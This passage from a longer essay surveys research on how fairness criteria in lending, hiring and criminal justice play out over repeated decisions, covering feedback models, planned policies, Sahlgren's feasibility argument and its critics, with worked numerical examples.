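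To hire the same share of each group, firms have to set a lower education cut-off for B, which gives them workers with the same range of ability from both groups. As B's workers build up good records, the group's reputation improves, education becomes cheaper for its next generation, and the two cut-offs converge. Hu and Chen prove that under the constraint there is one stable steady state, in which the groups are equal. In that state the constraint no longer affects whom firms hire. They also prove that if demand for skilled workers is strong enough to keep wages at their maximum, B ends up better off and A no worse off than under group-blind hiring.

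A lower cut-off does no harm in this model partly because firms can see how much education a worker has, so they never hire someone who has not invested. The employer in Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, promotes people who failed the test. Another reason is that B's costs fall as its record improves, while in Coate and Loury's model they stay fixed.

The theorem assumes that firms obey the constraint, so it does not establish that equality would survive a shock after the constraint is lifted. In the model of Paaßen and colleagues, equality would not survive such a shock. A temporary measure has a lasting effect only if the equal state is also stable under the rule that replaces the measure.

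### What fair decisions round by round can achieve

An institution could also look at the population afresh each round and choose a suitable rule for that round alone. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tier Balancing*, examine how far this can go. Each person has a hidden *tier*, H, between 0 and 1, which stands for something like their socio-economic position and is also their chance of repaying. The goal is for tiers to have the same distribution in both groups. With D = 1 for people the bank accepts and Y = 1 for people who would repay, the tier changes each round:

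H_next = H × [1 + α_D(2D − 1) + α_Y(2Y − 1)]

The tier cannot exceed 1. If α_D and α_Y are both 0.1, the tier rises by 20% for someone the bank accepts who would repay, falls by 20% for someone the bank rejects who would not repay, and stays the same for everyone else.

One round generally cannot reach the goal. Tang and colleagues compare each person's tier with the tier they would have had in the other group. With the numbers above, a round can only multiply a tier by 0.8, 1 or 1.2. Two unequal tiers can become equal in one round only if they already differ by a factor of exactly 1.2, 1.25 or 1.5, and this must hold for everyone. The only other exceptions are extreme cases, such as a bank that accepts everybody when all members of one group would repay and none of the other would.

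Repeating accurate decisions does not help either. Suppose the bank accepts exactly the people who would repay, which satisfies separation. Tang and colleagues prove, under an added assumption about how tiers relate to repayment, that the gap then grows in every round. It also grew over 20 rounds in their simulations. This agrees with the model of Paaßen and colleagues, though here the number of loans is not limited.

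A *counterfactually fair* rule, which would give each person the same decision if they belonged to the other group, can narrow the gap. The proof covers the case where only decisions change people's tiers (α_Y = 0), and it requires the effect of a decision, α_D, to be large enough. The minimum depends on the ratio of acceptances to rejections among people who would repay if they belonged to one group but not the other. If the bank accepts as many of these people as it rejects, any positive α_D is enough. If it accepts twice as many as it rejects, α_D must be above 0.26. At a ratio of about 3.4, the proof no longer applies.

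Tang and colleagues then simulated such a rule for 20 rounds, starting from the distribution of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and retraining the rule after each round. The gap narrowed until about round 12 and then widened again. The rule met its own fairness standard in every round, but it took no account of later rounds and lost some of its earlier progress.

### Planning the whole sequence

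Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, take later rounds into account when choosing a policy. The state in their lending example is a pair of numbers (a, b) that summarize what the bank believes about an applicant, whose expected chance of repaying is a/(a + b). A repaid loan adds 1 to a, and a default adds 1 to b. A refusal adds τ to b, because the applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price and become poorer. For example, an applicant who starts at (6, 4) has a 60% expected chance of repaying. This becomes 64% after a repaid loan, 55% after a default and, if τ is 0.5, 57% after a refusal.

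The bank maximizes its profit over time, less a penalty for risk. In the main version of the fairness requirement, applicants in both groups must receive loans at the same average rate over the whole future. The rates can differ in any one round as long as the differences average out. The average weights the round at time t by (1 − γ)γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, the first five rounds carry 41% of the total weight. A bank that lends to B at a rate 10 percentage points below A's for those five rounds can then comply by lending to B at a rate about 7 points above A's from then on.

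Wen and colleagues give two ways to find the best policy. If there are finitely many states and nobody changes group, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. Otherwise, they sample many policies, simulate each one, and concentrate the next samples around the most profitable of those that are fair enough. This method may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The best fair policy may have to decide some cases at random, which is never necessary without the fairness requirement.

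They tested the second method on simulated loan applicants, with parameters estimated partly from credit score data, and allowed a gap of up to 0.1 between white and minority applicants. They compared it with three alternatives: a race-blind policy with no fairness requirement, a *static* policy that would meet the requirement if decisions never changed the applicants, and a *cautious* policy that gives everyone the same chance of a loan so that no change in the applicants can make it unfair.

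| Policy | Bank's reward (parity) | Gap between groups (parity) | Bank's reward (equal opportunity) | Gap between groups (equal opportunity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Static | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Planned | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Cautious | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

The static policy missed the target for parity because the applicants changed in ways its design did not account for. Planning fixed this at almost no cost to the bank. But most of the improvement over the race-blind policy came from having a fairness requirement, and planning added a further 0.04 for parity and 0.01 for equal opportunity. Wen and colleagues chose τ and several other parameters by hand, so the simulation cannot show how much planning would matter to a real lender.

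### Choosing the resting point

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, also plan ahead, but they aim directly at the state the population settles into. They want one policy that the institution never has to change. They argue that when a policy changes often, people with the same features get different decisions at different times, and the institution may wait years to learn the effect of each version.

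The method uses the *stationary distribution*, a distribution of people over states that stays the same after another round of decisions. Suppose credit scores are either low or high. Under the bank's present policy, 30% of the low scorers in group A rise each year and 10% of the high scorers fall. In group B, 10% of the low scorers rise and 10% of the high scorers fall. Each group's distribution stops changing when as many people rise as fall, which happens when 75% of A and 50% of B have high scores.

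If the government cleared the debts of everyone in B, raising the whole group to high scores, 66% would still have high scores after five years and 55% after ten, and the share would eventually return to 50%. To bring B to 75%, someone has to permanently change the yearly rates at which its members' scores rise or fall, for example by raising the rate of rising to 30%. Rateike and colleagues show more generally that a one-off subsidy changes the path but not the long-run state, whereas a change to the lending policy, the cost of credit or the way scores respond can change the long-run state.

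In Hu and Chen's model, a temporary constraint could have a lasting effect because a worker's prospects depend on how the rest of the group is doing, which allows the labour market to settle in more than one state. Rateike and colleagues instead assume that a person's chance of moving from one score to another does not depend on anyone else. Each policy then has a single long-run state, which a temporary constraint at the start cannot change.

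Two conditions guarantee that a group settles into the same distribution of scores wherever it starts. People must be able to get from any score to any other in some number of rounds, and they must not move through the scores in a fixed cycle. Rateike and colleagues search by computer for the policy that does best on a chosen long-run goal while meeting these conditions and the chosen fairness requirements. In their main example, the bank maximizes its long-run profit while keeping the equal opportunity gap to at most 1 percentage point.

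They tested this on American credit scores in four bands, with two racial groups. A repaid loan earned the bank 0.2 and a default cost it 0.8. The planned policy settled at the fair state from every randomly chosen starting distribution they tried, and was only slightly less profitable than a policy that ignored fairness. Policies retrained every round were much less stable, and the one trained to be fair achieved fairness by lending to everyone. The early rounds of the planned policy could still be unfair.

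The simulation assumed that repaying a loan tends to raise a borrower's score and that defaulting leaves it unchanged rather than lowering it. Rateike and colleagues also had to know how scores change. In a second test, on the COMPAS data, the gap in the long-run state was 0.9 percentage points when they used the true changes and 7 points when they estimated the changes from simulated past records.

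A fair long-run state of this kind may still leave the criteria in conflict. Equal opportunity can hold while the groups' base rates differ, and sufficiency and full separation are then still incompatible. A policymaker can use the framework to require equal base rates as well, but a policy that achieves them may not exist.

### Keeping acceptance within reach

Both planning methods require a model or simulation of how decisions change people. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes a less demanding criterion, under which the same share of each group's rejected people could be accepted after a limited amount of effort. Suppose the bank rejects 50 people from A and 70 from B, and a rejected person could realistically raise their score by 30 points. If this would be enough for 15 people from A and 14 from B, the shares are 30% and 20%, so the criterion is not met. Demographic parity would not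 reveal this difference, because it does not depend on how far below the cut-off the rejected people are.

Only features that people can improve, such as income or education, count, and not those they can change without becoming more qualified. An older criterion, *equal recourse*, equalizes the average effort that rejected people would need to be accepted, but one person very far below the cut-off can distort that average.

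*Equal Improvability* applies the criterion by adding a penalty for unequal shares when training a classifier, and it tests three ways of calculating that penalty. The table gives the results for the method with the lowest error rate. The gap is the largest difference between one group's share and the overall share.

| Data | Ordinary training: error / gap | With the penalty: error / gap |
|---|---|---|
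| Synthetic, 20,000 people | 22.1% / 11.7 points | 24.6% / 0.2 points |
| German credit, 1,000 people, by age | 22.0% / 4.1 points | 23.7% / 1.5 points |
| California incomes, 195,665 people, by sex | 18.4% / 3.1 points | 19.3% / 0.6 points |

The criterion applies to each round separately and does not aim for a particular long-run state, so whether it helps in the long run depends on how people respond. *Equal Improvability* tests this in a simulation where rejected people improve a single feature and the institution then chooses a new cut-off for each group. From four starting points, the two groups' distributions grew closer faster under the criterion than under demographic parity, equal recourse or ordinary training.

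In this simulation, people put in less effort the further they are below the cut-off. Someone a distance d below it improves by 1/(d + 0.25)². A person 1 unit below therefore gains 0.64, while a person just short of the cut-off gains almost 16, although the groups' averages start at most 1 unit apart. People near the cut-off therefore strongly influence the outcome. In another simulation with a different model of how people change, most of the other criteria widened the long-run gap, while equal improvability still reduced it.

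## The case for reform outside the algorithm

In the models so far, the bank narrows the gap between the two groups by choosing rules that change who saves, trains or repays. But much of what makes people in group B less able to repay, such as low wages and poor schooling, is outside a bank's control. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, argues that people can remove such inequalities by acting together, and that fairness criteria which conflict today can then be met at the same time. On this view, the important changes happen in schools, housing and welfare, before anyone applies for a loan.

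### What people can change

Sahlgren's argument uses *feasibility*, a concept from political philosophy. An outcome is feasible if people could plausibly bring it about, which is a stricter test than possibility. *Hard constraints* on feasibility, such as the laws of logic and physics, cannot change. *Soft constraints*, such as customs, institutions, budgets and motives, make an outcome less likely, but people can alter them. For example, if a government raises taxes to pay for a fairer distribution of income, some people may work less or evade the tax, which makes the policy harder to carry out but not impossible.

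Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, criticize the argument but also summarize it. Their summary and Sahlgren's own abstract together give these steps:

1. A model that makes mistakes can meet separation and sufficiency together only if the groups have equal base rates.
2. No law of logic or nature keeps base rates unequal. Social conditions do, so the inequality is a soft constraint.
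3. An outcome that is infeasible now (*synchronically* infeasible) may be feasible later (*diachronically* feasible) if people take the right technical and political steps in the meantime.
4. Collective effort can remove the inequalities that feed into a particular decision, most readily when the decision covers a restricted population.
5. Meeting both criteria is therefore feasible over time, at least in some local settings.

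The first step is the impossibility theorem, and the second is hard to deny. The third holds for soft constraints in general. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, a claim about what reforms achieve, which needs evidence from actual reforms. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that the institution will choose a rule that meets both criteria once the base rates are equal.

An advantage of the local version is that it is useful even when base rates do not match exactly. Suppose 42% of group A and 40% of group B would repay in one town. If the bank's predictive value and true positive rate are 0.7 for both groups, its false positive rates are 0.22 and 0.20, compared with 0.30 and 0.13 when the base rates were 50% and 30%.

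### Why a perfect prediction would not be enough

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the conflict looks so hard to escape because researchers study decisions in isolation. They take as given both the differences between the people who come before a court and what the court does to those it judges unfavorably. Green calls this approach *formal algorithmic fairness*, after formal equality, the principle of treating like cases alike. A college that admits students strictly on their grades can satisfy formal equality while reproducing the unequal schooling that produced the grades. *Substantive* equality aims to remove the social hierarchies behind such differences.

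Green's best argument concerns a risk tool that never makes a mistake, which would meet both separation and sufficiency. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the tool would label exactly those shares high risk. If judges detained everyone with that label, they would jail Black defendants at a higher rate. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, so the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that discrimination had imposed on them, even though the tool met both criteria. Paaßen and colleagues modeled a similar case, in which an institution that made no errors shut one group out entirely.

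Green draws on legal scholars and philosophers who had met similar dilemmas. Martha Minow, for example, observed that treating everyone the same can preserve the effects of past discrimination, while special treatment can stigmatize the people it is meant to help. Minow's way out was to question the social arrangements that make a difference between people matter so much. Green turns this approach into a method with three steps:

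1. Ask whether the difference between the groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, the usual fairness criteria are an appropriate guide.
2. Look for reforms on either side of the decision. A *relational* reform reduces the difference between the groups before the decision. A *structural* reform reduces the harm to people whom the decision goes against.
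3. Ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms, without assuming that it could.

For pretrial detention, Green answers yes to both questions in the first step. Detention adds to existing disadvantage because it makes a conviction more likely and later employment less likely. Relational reforms would include better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which reduce crime according to studies Green cites. Structural reforms would include detaining fewer people. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and have seen no increase in reoffending. Courts could also respond to high risk with material support instead of jail. Algorithms could then help people get housing or welfare, speed up the clearing of criminal records, or identify defendants who would benefit from support.

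Only relational reforms, not general improvements, can remove the mathematical conflict. Suppose a housing program cut reoffending by a tenth in both groups, from 51% to 46% among Black defendants and from 39% to 35% among white defendants. If the tool has the same predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rates are proportional to the groups' odds of reoffending. The false positive rate for Black defendants would therefore fall from 1.63 to 1.57 times the rate for white defendants. If reoffending among white defendants stayed at 39%, reforms would have to cut reoffending among Black defendants by nearly a quarter to make the criteria compatible.

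Structural reform leaves the conflict between fairness criteria in place but makes its consequences less serious. In ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. This gap is a serious injustice if the label leads to jail, but if the label leads to support, it means Black defendants are more often offered help, such as with housing, that they did not strictly need. The two kinds of reform may also support each other. Green cites research by Dobbie and colleagues finding that pretrial detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to commit crimes later, so detaining fewer people could remove part of the difference in base rates.

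Narayanan (2025), who co-wrote the textbook that contains *Classification*, takes a similar position in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He thinks the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a vague connection with what happens to people, so assessing the harm means examining the organizations that use the algorithms and the politics around them.

### When a quota has done its work

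Reformers also need a way to tell whether a reform has succeeded. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, propose that decision-makers state an ethical goal, choose a formula that expresses it, and model how each available measure would affect that goal over time. They call this *dynamic fairness modelling*. Their main example is gender quotas for company boards, which involve no software. Several European countries require the boards of listed companies to include a minimum share of women, typically between 30% and 40%. Norway introduced a 40% minimum in 2006.

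Demographic parity is the obvious formula for a balanced board. Governments usually give companies a few years to meet a quota, so they treat parity as a future target and not as a test of each appointment. In a 2010 survey in the European Union, 77% of respondents wanted more women in management, but only 19% favored legal quotas as the means.

Schwöbel and Remmers then ask how to reach the target. If companies apply a quota to every appointment and the pool of qualified candidates never changes, parity lasts only as long as the quota does. They regard this as a failure, and note that the UN convention on discrimination against women requires special measures to stop once they have achieved equality of opportunity and treatment. They want appointments to settle at parity without a quota. Similarly, the effect of Hu and Chen's temporary hiring constraint could last only if equality was stable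 under the rule that replaced it.

This reasoning led Schwöbel and Remmers from the goal of balanced representation to one they considered more complete, improving women's ability to compete for the positions. Possible measures include developing female talent at universities and requiring companies to nominate a man and a woman for every position. Schwöbel and Remmers are more doubtful about flexible hours and part-time work, which may reinforce the traditional division of work at home. Quotas could still help, since more women on boards means more role models, which may make other women more willing to compete.

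They also point out that more women might qualify if the qualifications changed. In 2019, 46% of women aged 30 to 34 in the EU had completed higher education, compared with 35% of men. If a board required only a degree, women would make up 57% of the qualified people in that age group, assuming equal numbers of men and women. If it required ten years as a chief executive, very few of the qualified people would be women. A company can therefore change the base rates by changing what it counts as qualified. A bank has less freedom to do this, because whether someone repays a loan is a matter of fact.

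The example assumes that men and women would choose similar careers if they were equally free to, which Schwöbel and Remmers admit is somewhat controversial. Their method also requires a model of how an appointment or a loan affects people years later, which they acknowledge is difficult to build.

### How far a local success reaches

Erman and colleagues accept that base rates are easier to equalize in a restricted setting. But they object that almost any ideal is attainable if the setting is narrow enough, so success there may mean little elsewhere. An institution could even exploit this by narrowing the setting, without improving anyone's prospects.

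Suppose the bank's 200 applicants live in two districts. In the richer district, 60% of applicants from each group would repay, and in the poorer one, 20% would. Three quarters of A's applicants live in the richer district and three quarters of B's in the poorer one, so the overall base rates are 50% for A and 30% for B, as before. The bank opens a branch in each district, and each branch uses its own rule.

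| | Richer district (A / B) | Poorer district (A / B) | Whole bank (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 75 / 25 | 25 / 75 | 100 / 100 |
| Qualified | 45 / 15 | 5 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
| Accepted | 45 / 15 | 3 / 9 | 48 / 24 |
| True positive rate | 80% / 80% | 40% / 40% | 76% / 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% / 30% | 5% / 5% | 20% / 9% |
| Predictive value | 80% / 80% | 67% / 67% | 79% / 75% |

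Demographic parity, separation and sufficiency all hold at each branch, although both branches make mistakes, but all three fail across the whole bank. A qualified applicant from group B has a 60% chance of a loan and one from group A has a 76% chance, because more of B's applicants live where the bank lends cautiously. The bank meets the criteria only when they are measured separately at each branch.

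By contrast, a local reform that changes people's circumstances can equalize base rates across the whole bank. If better jobs raised the share of people able to repay in the poorer district from 20% to 60%, the bank-wide base rate would be 60% for both groups, even though the reform ignored group membership. Sahlgren's abstract refers to eliminating inequalities, so the argument is about reforms of this kind. But the example shows why equal rates within a local setting are weak evidence that such a reform has taken place.

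Erman and colleagues add that using a model only in a narrow setting is not always better, even when the criteria hold there. People might reasonably accept some inequality in base rates to use the model more widely, if that would make society as a whole fairer.

### How long "later" is

Another objection is that the distinction between what is feasible now and what is feasible later does not specify when "later" is. It could mean next year's data or the distant future, and the world can change less if the criteria have to hold sooner.

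Suppose that reforms raise the share of B able to repay by one percentage point a year, while A's share stays at 50%. The base rates would then be equal after 20 years. An argument that the criteria can be met "over time" applies equally to this case and to one that takes two years, but a government deciding whether to rely on the argument would want to know how long the change would take.

Schwöbel and Remmers think their approach suits governments and public institutions better than companies, which tend to plan over shorter periods. But governments face political obstacles. Erman and colleagues note that philosophers often treat political feasibility as the sum of what individuals could do, whereas politics involves conflicting interests, ideological disagreement and uncertainty about the long-term effects of laws. A reform may therefore fail to pass even if it is affordable and technically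 simple.

They also warn against giving present feasibility too much weight in deciding what justice requires. Many people once thought that abolishing slavery or letting women vote was infeasible, so principles restricted to what seemed feasible would have been too conservative. These cases also support Sahlgren's third step, because the soft constraints changed in both.

### Which inequalities matter

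Erman and colleagues' most important objection is that feasibility doesn't determine which base rates ought to be equal. The theorem applies to any two groups with different base rates, including people with large and small feet. Few people would think it unjust if those two groups repaid loans at different rates for some harmless reason, but many would object to a decision that reinforced unfairness between men and women. Feasibility also doesn't determine what to do when base rates can't be made equal, including whether to stop using the model. They argue that the model may still be the most just option, depending on the alternatives, and that only moral analysis of the particular case can decide this.

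Sahlgren (2025) responded in the same journal with a short article, *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness*. Sahlgren's earlier workshop paper, *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), describes several ways of pursuing fairness under unjust conditions, two of which are relevant to these objections.

One approach is *transitional*. It treats the fairness criteria as targets that models should eventually meet, through a series of steps rather than a single correction. Some of these steps have nothing to do with computers, and each has to be feasible, effective and morally permissible. The other approach is *comparative* and comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can rank the available options without knowing what perfect justice would be. On this view, a court could adopt a tool because it did better in several respects than the judges' present practice, even though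 it violated separation. This partly answers the question about the second-best option.

Neither approach removes the need for moral judgment. The workshop paper lists how to justifiably balance short-term and long-term effects on different groups as a question that a transitional approach still has to answer. Sahlgren and the three critics are closer on this point than their exchange might suggest. They differ over how much it helps to know that equal base rates are feasible somewhere, at some time. That knowledge helps refute the claim that the criteria can never be compatible for an imperfect model. It is much less useful to a particular court or bank, which needs to know what would close the gap in its own population, how quickly, and who would be made worse off.

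### Equal base rates as a goal or a condition

Sahlgren's argument centers on base rates because the criteria depend on them, but this does not show that justice requires equal base rates. If a recession cut the share of A able to repay from 50% to 30%, the bank could meet demographic parity, separation and sufficiency together, but nobody in B would be better off and 20 people in A would be worse off. A company could also meet all three criteria by redefining "qualified" until the groups' rates matched. Some redefinitions would be improvements, such as dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, while others would hide the problem, and meeting the criteria does not show which kind a redefinition is.

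Equal base rates are not always necessary for justice either. In Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, a third of older applicants and a tenth of younger ones would repay. If the younger applicants have only had less time to save, and will be as well off as the older ones when they reach the same age, the difference does not seem to be an injustice that a reformer should correct. The bank still cannot meet separation and sufficiency for the two age groups at once.

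Green's approach and that of Schwöbel and Remmers handle this better because both start from the injustice. If B's lower base rate comes from discrimination in schools or hiring, the reason to act is that discrimination harms people, mostly in ways that have nothing to do with loans. Equal base rates would then be one sign that the reforms had worked, and compatible criteria would be a useful by-product. That sign can mislead in both directions, as the recession and the age groups show, so reformers have to find out why the base rates differ before trying to equalize them. Sahlgren's conclusion is compatible with this if collective action removes only the unjust inequalities, but identifying those requires a theory of justice.

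The bank must also choose a lending rule for the years before any reform takes effect, and that rule could help or hinder the reform, depending on how loans, defaults and refusals affect people in B.

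## Whether feedback from decisions narrows or widens gaps between groups

If the bank lends to more people in group B, some will repay and build a credit record, while others will default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Whether B catches up or falls further behind depends on which effect is larger. Paaßen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every acceptance helps the group, even a loan that goes bad. Without that assumption, a fairness criterion that makes the bank lend more to B can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

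### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x), and their score then rises or falls depending on whether they repaid. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default costs 150, so a loan changes a borrower's score on average by

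Δ(x) = 75 × ρ(x) − 150 × (1 − ρ(x))

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repaying is above 2/3. A refusal leaves the score unchanged. A bank that gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default breaks even at a chance of 0.8. A bank that cares only about profit therefore refuses people whose chance is between 2/3 and 0.8, although a loan would raise their scores on average.

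Suppose B's 100 applicants have the following chances of repaying, which average 30%.

| Chance of repaying | People in B | Average score change per borrower | Bank's profit per loan | B's average change if the bank lends down to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +52.5 | +0.5 | +5.25 |
| 70% | 10 | +7.5 | −0.5 | +6.00 |
| 50% | 10 | −37.5 | −1.5 | +2.25 |
| 30% | 10 | −82.5 | −2.5 | −6.00 |
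| 10% | 60 | −127.5 | −3.5 | −82.50 |

The last column shows what Liu and colleagues call the *outcome curve*, the change in a group's average score at each acceptance rate. The profit-seeking bank accepts 10% of B. At rates between 10% and 22%, B's average score rises more than it would under profit-seeking, with the largest gain at 20%. Between 22% and about 33%, B still gains, but less than under profit-seeking, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. Above about 33%, the loans lower B's average score, which they call *active harm*.

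Even at the peak, four of the 20 people who get loans can be expected to default and lose 150 points each, while the other 16 repay and gain 75 each.

### Where a fairness criterion lands on the curve

Liu and colleagues prove that profit-seeking alone never causes active harm if the bank needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does, as it does here (0.8 against 2/3). Fairness criteria don't guarantee this and can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending partly on how large each group is.

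Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants from A have a 90% chance of repaying, 10 have a 70% chance, 10 have a 30% chance and 40 have a 10% chance, which gives the usual base rate of 50%. A profit-seeking bank accepts 40% of A. The table shows what happens when the bank maximizes profit while meeting demographic parity or equal opportunity (equal true positive rates).

| Rule | Accepted (A / B) | Average score change (A / B) | Growth in the gap |
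|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 40% / 10% | +21.0 / +5.25 | 15.75 |
| Parity, A twice as large as B | 20% / 20% | +10.5 / +6.00 | 4.50 |
| Parity, A four times as large | 30% / 30% | +15.75 / +2.25 | 13.50 |
| Parity, A six times as large | 40% / 40% | +21.0 / −6.00 | 27.00 |
| Equal opportunity, A six times as large | 39% / 30% | +20.4 / +2.25 | 18.17 |

When B is a small minority, making bad loans to B costs the bank less than giving up good loans to A, so parity lowers B's average score. When A is only twice as large as B, the gap grows much less under parity than under profit-seeking, but mostly because A gets half as many loans.

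In this example equal opportunity does less damage than parity, and Liu and colleagues give general conditions for this. They also found cases where parity helps and equal opportunity harms. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to make fewer loans to B than it would if it only sought profit. If B's 30 repayers were easier to identify, with 25 people having a 90% chance of repaying and 75 having a 10% chance, the profit-seeking bank would lend to the 25 and reach 75% of B's repayers, compared with 72% of A's. Unless B is much larger than A, the least costly way to equalize the two rates is to refuse one of those 25 people.

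Liu and colleagues tested the model on credit scores from 2003, which Tang and colleagues and others later used too. The US Federal Reserve had compiled the scores, along with the share of people at each score who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. The simulated population was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity caused active harm to the Black group, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking gave it similar gains. When a default cost ten times as much, neither parity nor equal opportunity caused active harm. At that ratio the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 0.91, so it starts from a much lower acceptance rate.

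Fairness criteria are more likely to help if the bank systematically underestimates B's scores, because without them it would lend too little to B. Liu and colleagues also propose aiming directly for the peak of the curve instead of using the criteria. The bank would maximize the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting how much profit it gives up. In B's case, it would lend to the ten people with a 70% chance of repaying, at a cost equal to its earnings from five repaid loans. Unlike the fairness criteria, this approach requires the bank to know the curve.

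### After many rounds

Results from a single round may be misleading because scores keep changing. Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues at Google simulated the same lending problem over 100 steps. Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym* that a bank that met equal opportunity made far more loans to the disadvantaged group than a profit-seeking bank did, but the gap in credit scores grew wider. Whether the group was better off depends on whether loans or credit scores are the better measure of welfare. This question does not arise in the one-step model, which tracks only scores.

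The simulations also showed that meeting equal opportunity at every step does not equalize true positive rates over the whole period. Suppose the bank accepts 50% of qualified applicants in both groups in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 50 qualified applicants each year, while B has 30 in the first year and only 10 in the second, after some defaults. Over the two years the bank accepts 70 of A's 100 qualified applicants (70%) and 24 of B's 40 (60%), a gap that an auditor would miss by checking each year separately.

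A more recent lending simulation, *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), also found that results depend on what the bank equalizes. Under objectives based on equal opportunity, between a fifth and a quarter of each group never received a loan, and the disadvantaged group's access to credit declined throughout. Only one of the fairness objectives it tested kept both groups' results equitable over time, and that objective was based on the outcomes of loans rather than on the lending decisions.

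### Whether acceptance helps people qualify

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, study where the groups end up if the bank applies the same criterion forever. Each year a person is either qualified or not, and the bank sees only imperfect evidence of which. Whether they are qualified next year depends on whether they are qualified now and on the bank's decision, so each group has four *transition probabilities*. The group settles at the base rate

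p = u/(u + 1 − q)

where q is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and u is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified, both averaged over the bank's decisions.

Acceptance can work in two directions. It may give people resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may reduce their reason to make an effort, the "lack of motivation" effect. The table gives an example of each. The strict rule accepts 30% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people, and the lenient one accepts 70% and 30%. (In the paper, the bank adjusts its cut-offs as the base rates change, but here the rates stay fixed.)

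| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified and refused: chance of qualifying next year | 10% | 30% |
| Unqualified and accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Qualified and refused | 60% | 90% |
| Qualified and accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Long-run base rate, strict rule | 28% | 60% |
| Long-run base rate, lenient rule | 46% | 44% |

A more lenient rule raises a group's base rate under the leg-up effect and lowers it under the lack-of-motivation effect. A fairness criterion generally makes the bank more lenient toward the disadvantaged group and stricter toward the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the evidence works the same way for both groups but their transitions differ, parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap under the leg-up effect and widen it under the lack-of-motivation effect. The disadvantaged group stays behind in either case. The lack-of-motivation case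 resembles Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which workers have less reason to acquire a skill because the employer promotes people who fail the test.

The result is less simple when the groups have the same transitions but the evidence differs. Suppose unqualified people in B tend to look worse on paper than unqualified people in A. Fewer of them get loans, so fewer become qualified, and B's base rate settles lower. If good loans are profitable enough, equal opportunity always narrows this gap, while parity may narrow it or reverse it, leaving A behind B. If the two groups would have reached the same base rate without either criterion, imposing parity or equal opportunity creates a gap whenever the evidence differs between them.

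Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on the 2003 credit scores, assuming a leg-up effect. When both groups had the same transitions, parity generally brought their repayment rates together. Equal opportunity sometimes increased inequality. Liu and colleagues had found parity harmful on the same data. The findings differ because Zhang and colleagues assumed that a loan makes an unqualified person more likely to qualify next time, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed that a default lowers their credit score by 150 points. The data do not record how the loans changed anyone's later ability to repay, so they cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

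The rate of a trait in a group may also never settle. Zhang and colleagues tried many sets of transitions in simulations based on the COMPAS data, where the decision is detention and the trait is reoffending. When detention made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate swung back and forth in 29% of the settings, plausibly because high reoffending leads to more detention, which lowers reoffending and then detention. There were no such swings when detention made people more likely to reoffend, which is the effect that Green's sources support.

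### When people stop applying

A lender's decisions can also change who applies. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) models a service that people leave if it treats them badly. If a group gains β new users each period and each existing user stays with probability π, its size settles at β/(1 − π).

Suppose 100 native and 100 non-native speakers start using a speech recognition product each month. It works better for native speakers, and 90% of them stay from month to month, compared with 80% of non-native speakers. At these rates, the groups would settle at 1,000 and 500 users. But a developer who retrains the product to minimize average error would then tune it further toward native speakers, because there are twice as many of them. If 95% of native speakers and 70% of non-native speakers then stay each month, the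 groups will approach 2,000 and 333 users.

Zhang and colleagues prove that once one group's share starts to shrink in this way, it keeps shrinking if the developer applies the same cut-off to both groups, or enforces parity or equal opportunity. Each of these rules ties the groups' cut-offs together, so the developer has to compromise between what suits each group, and the larger group has more influence. Requiring equal overall error in the two groups stops the decline, because error drives people away in this version of the model. A criterion preserves a group's share only if it equalizes whatever makes people leave, so equalizing error would not be the right remedy if refusals drove people away instead.

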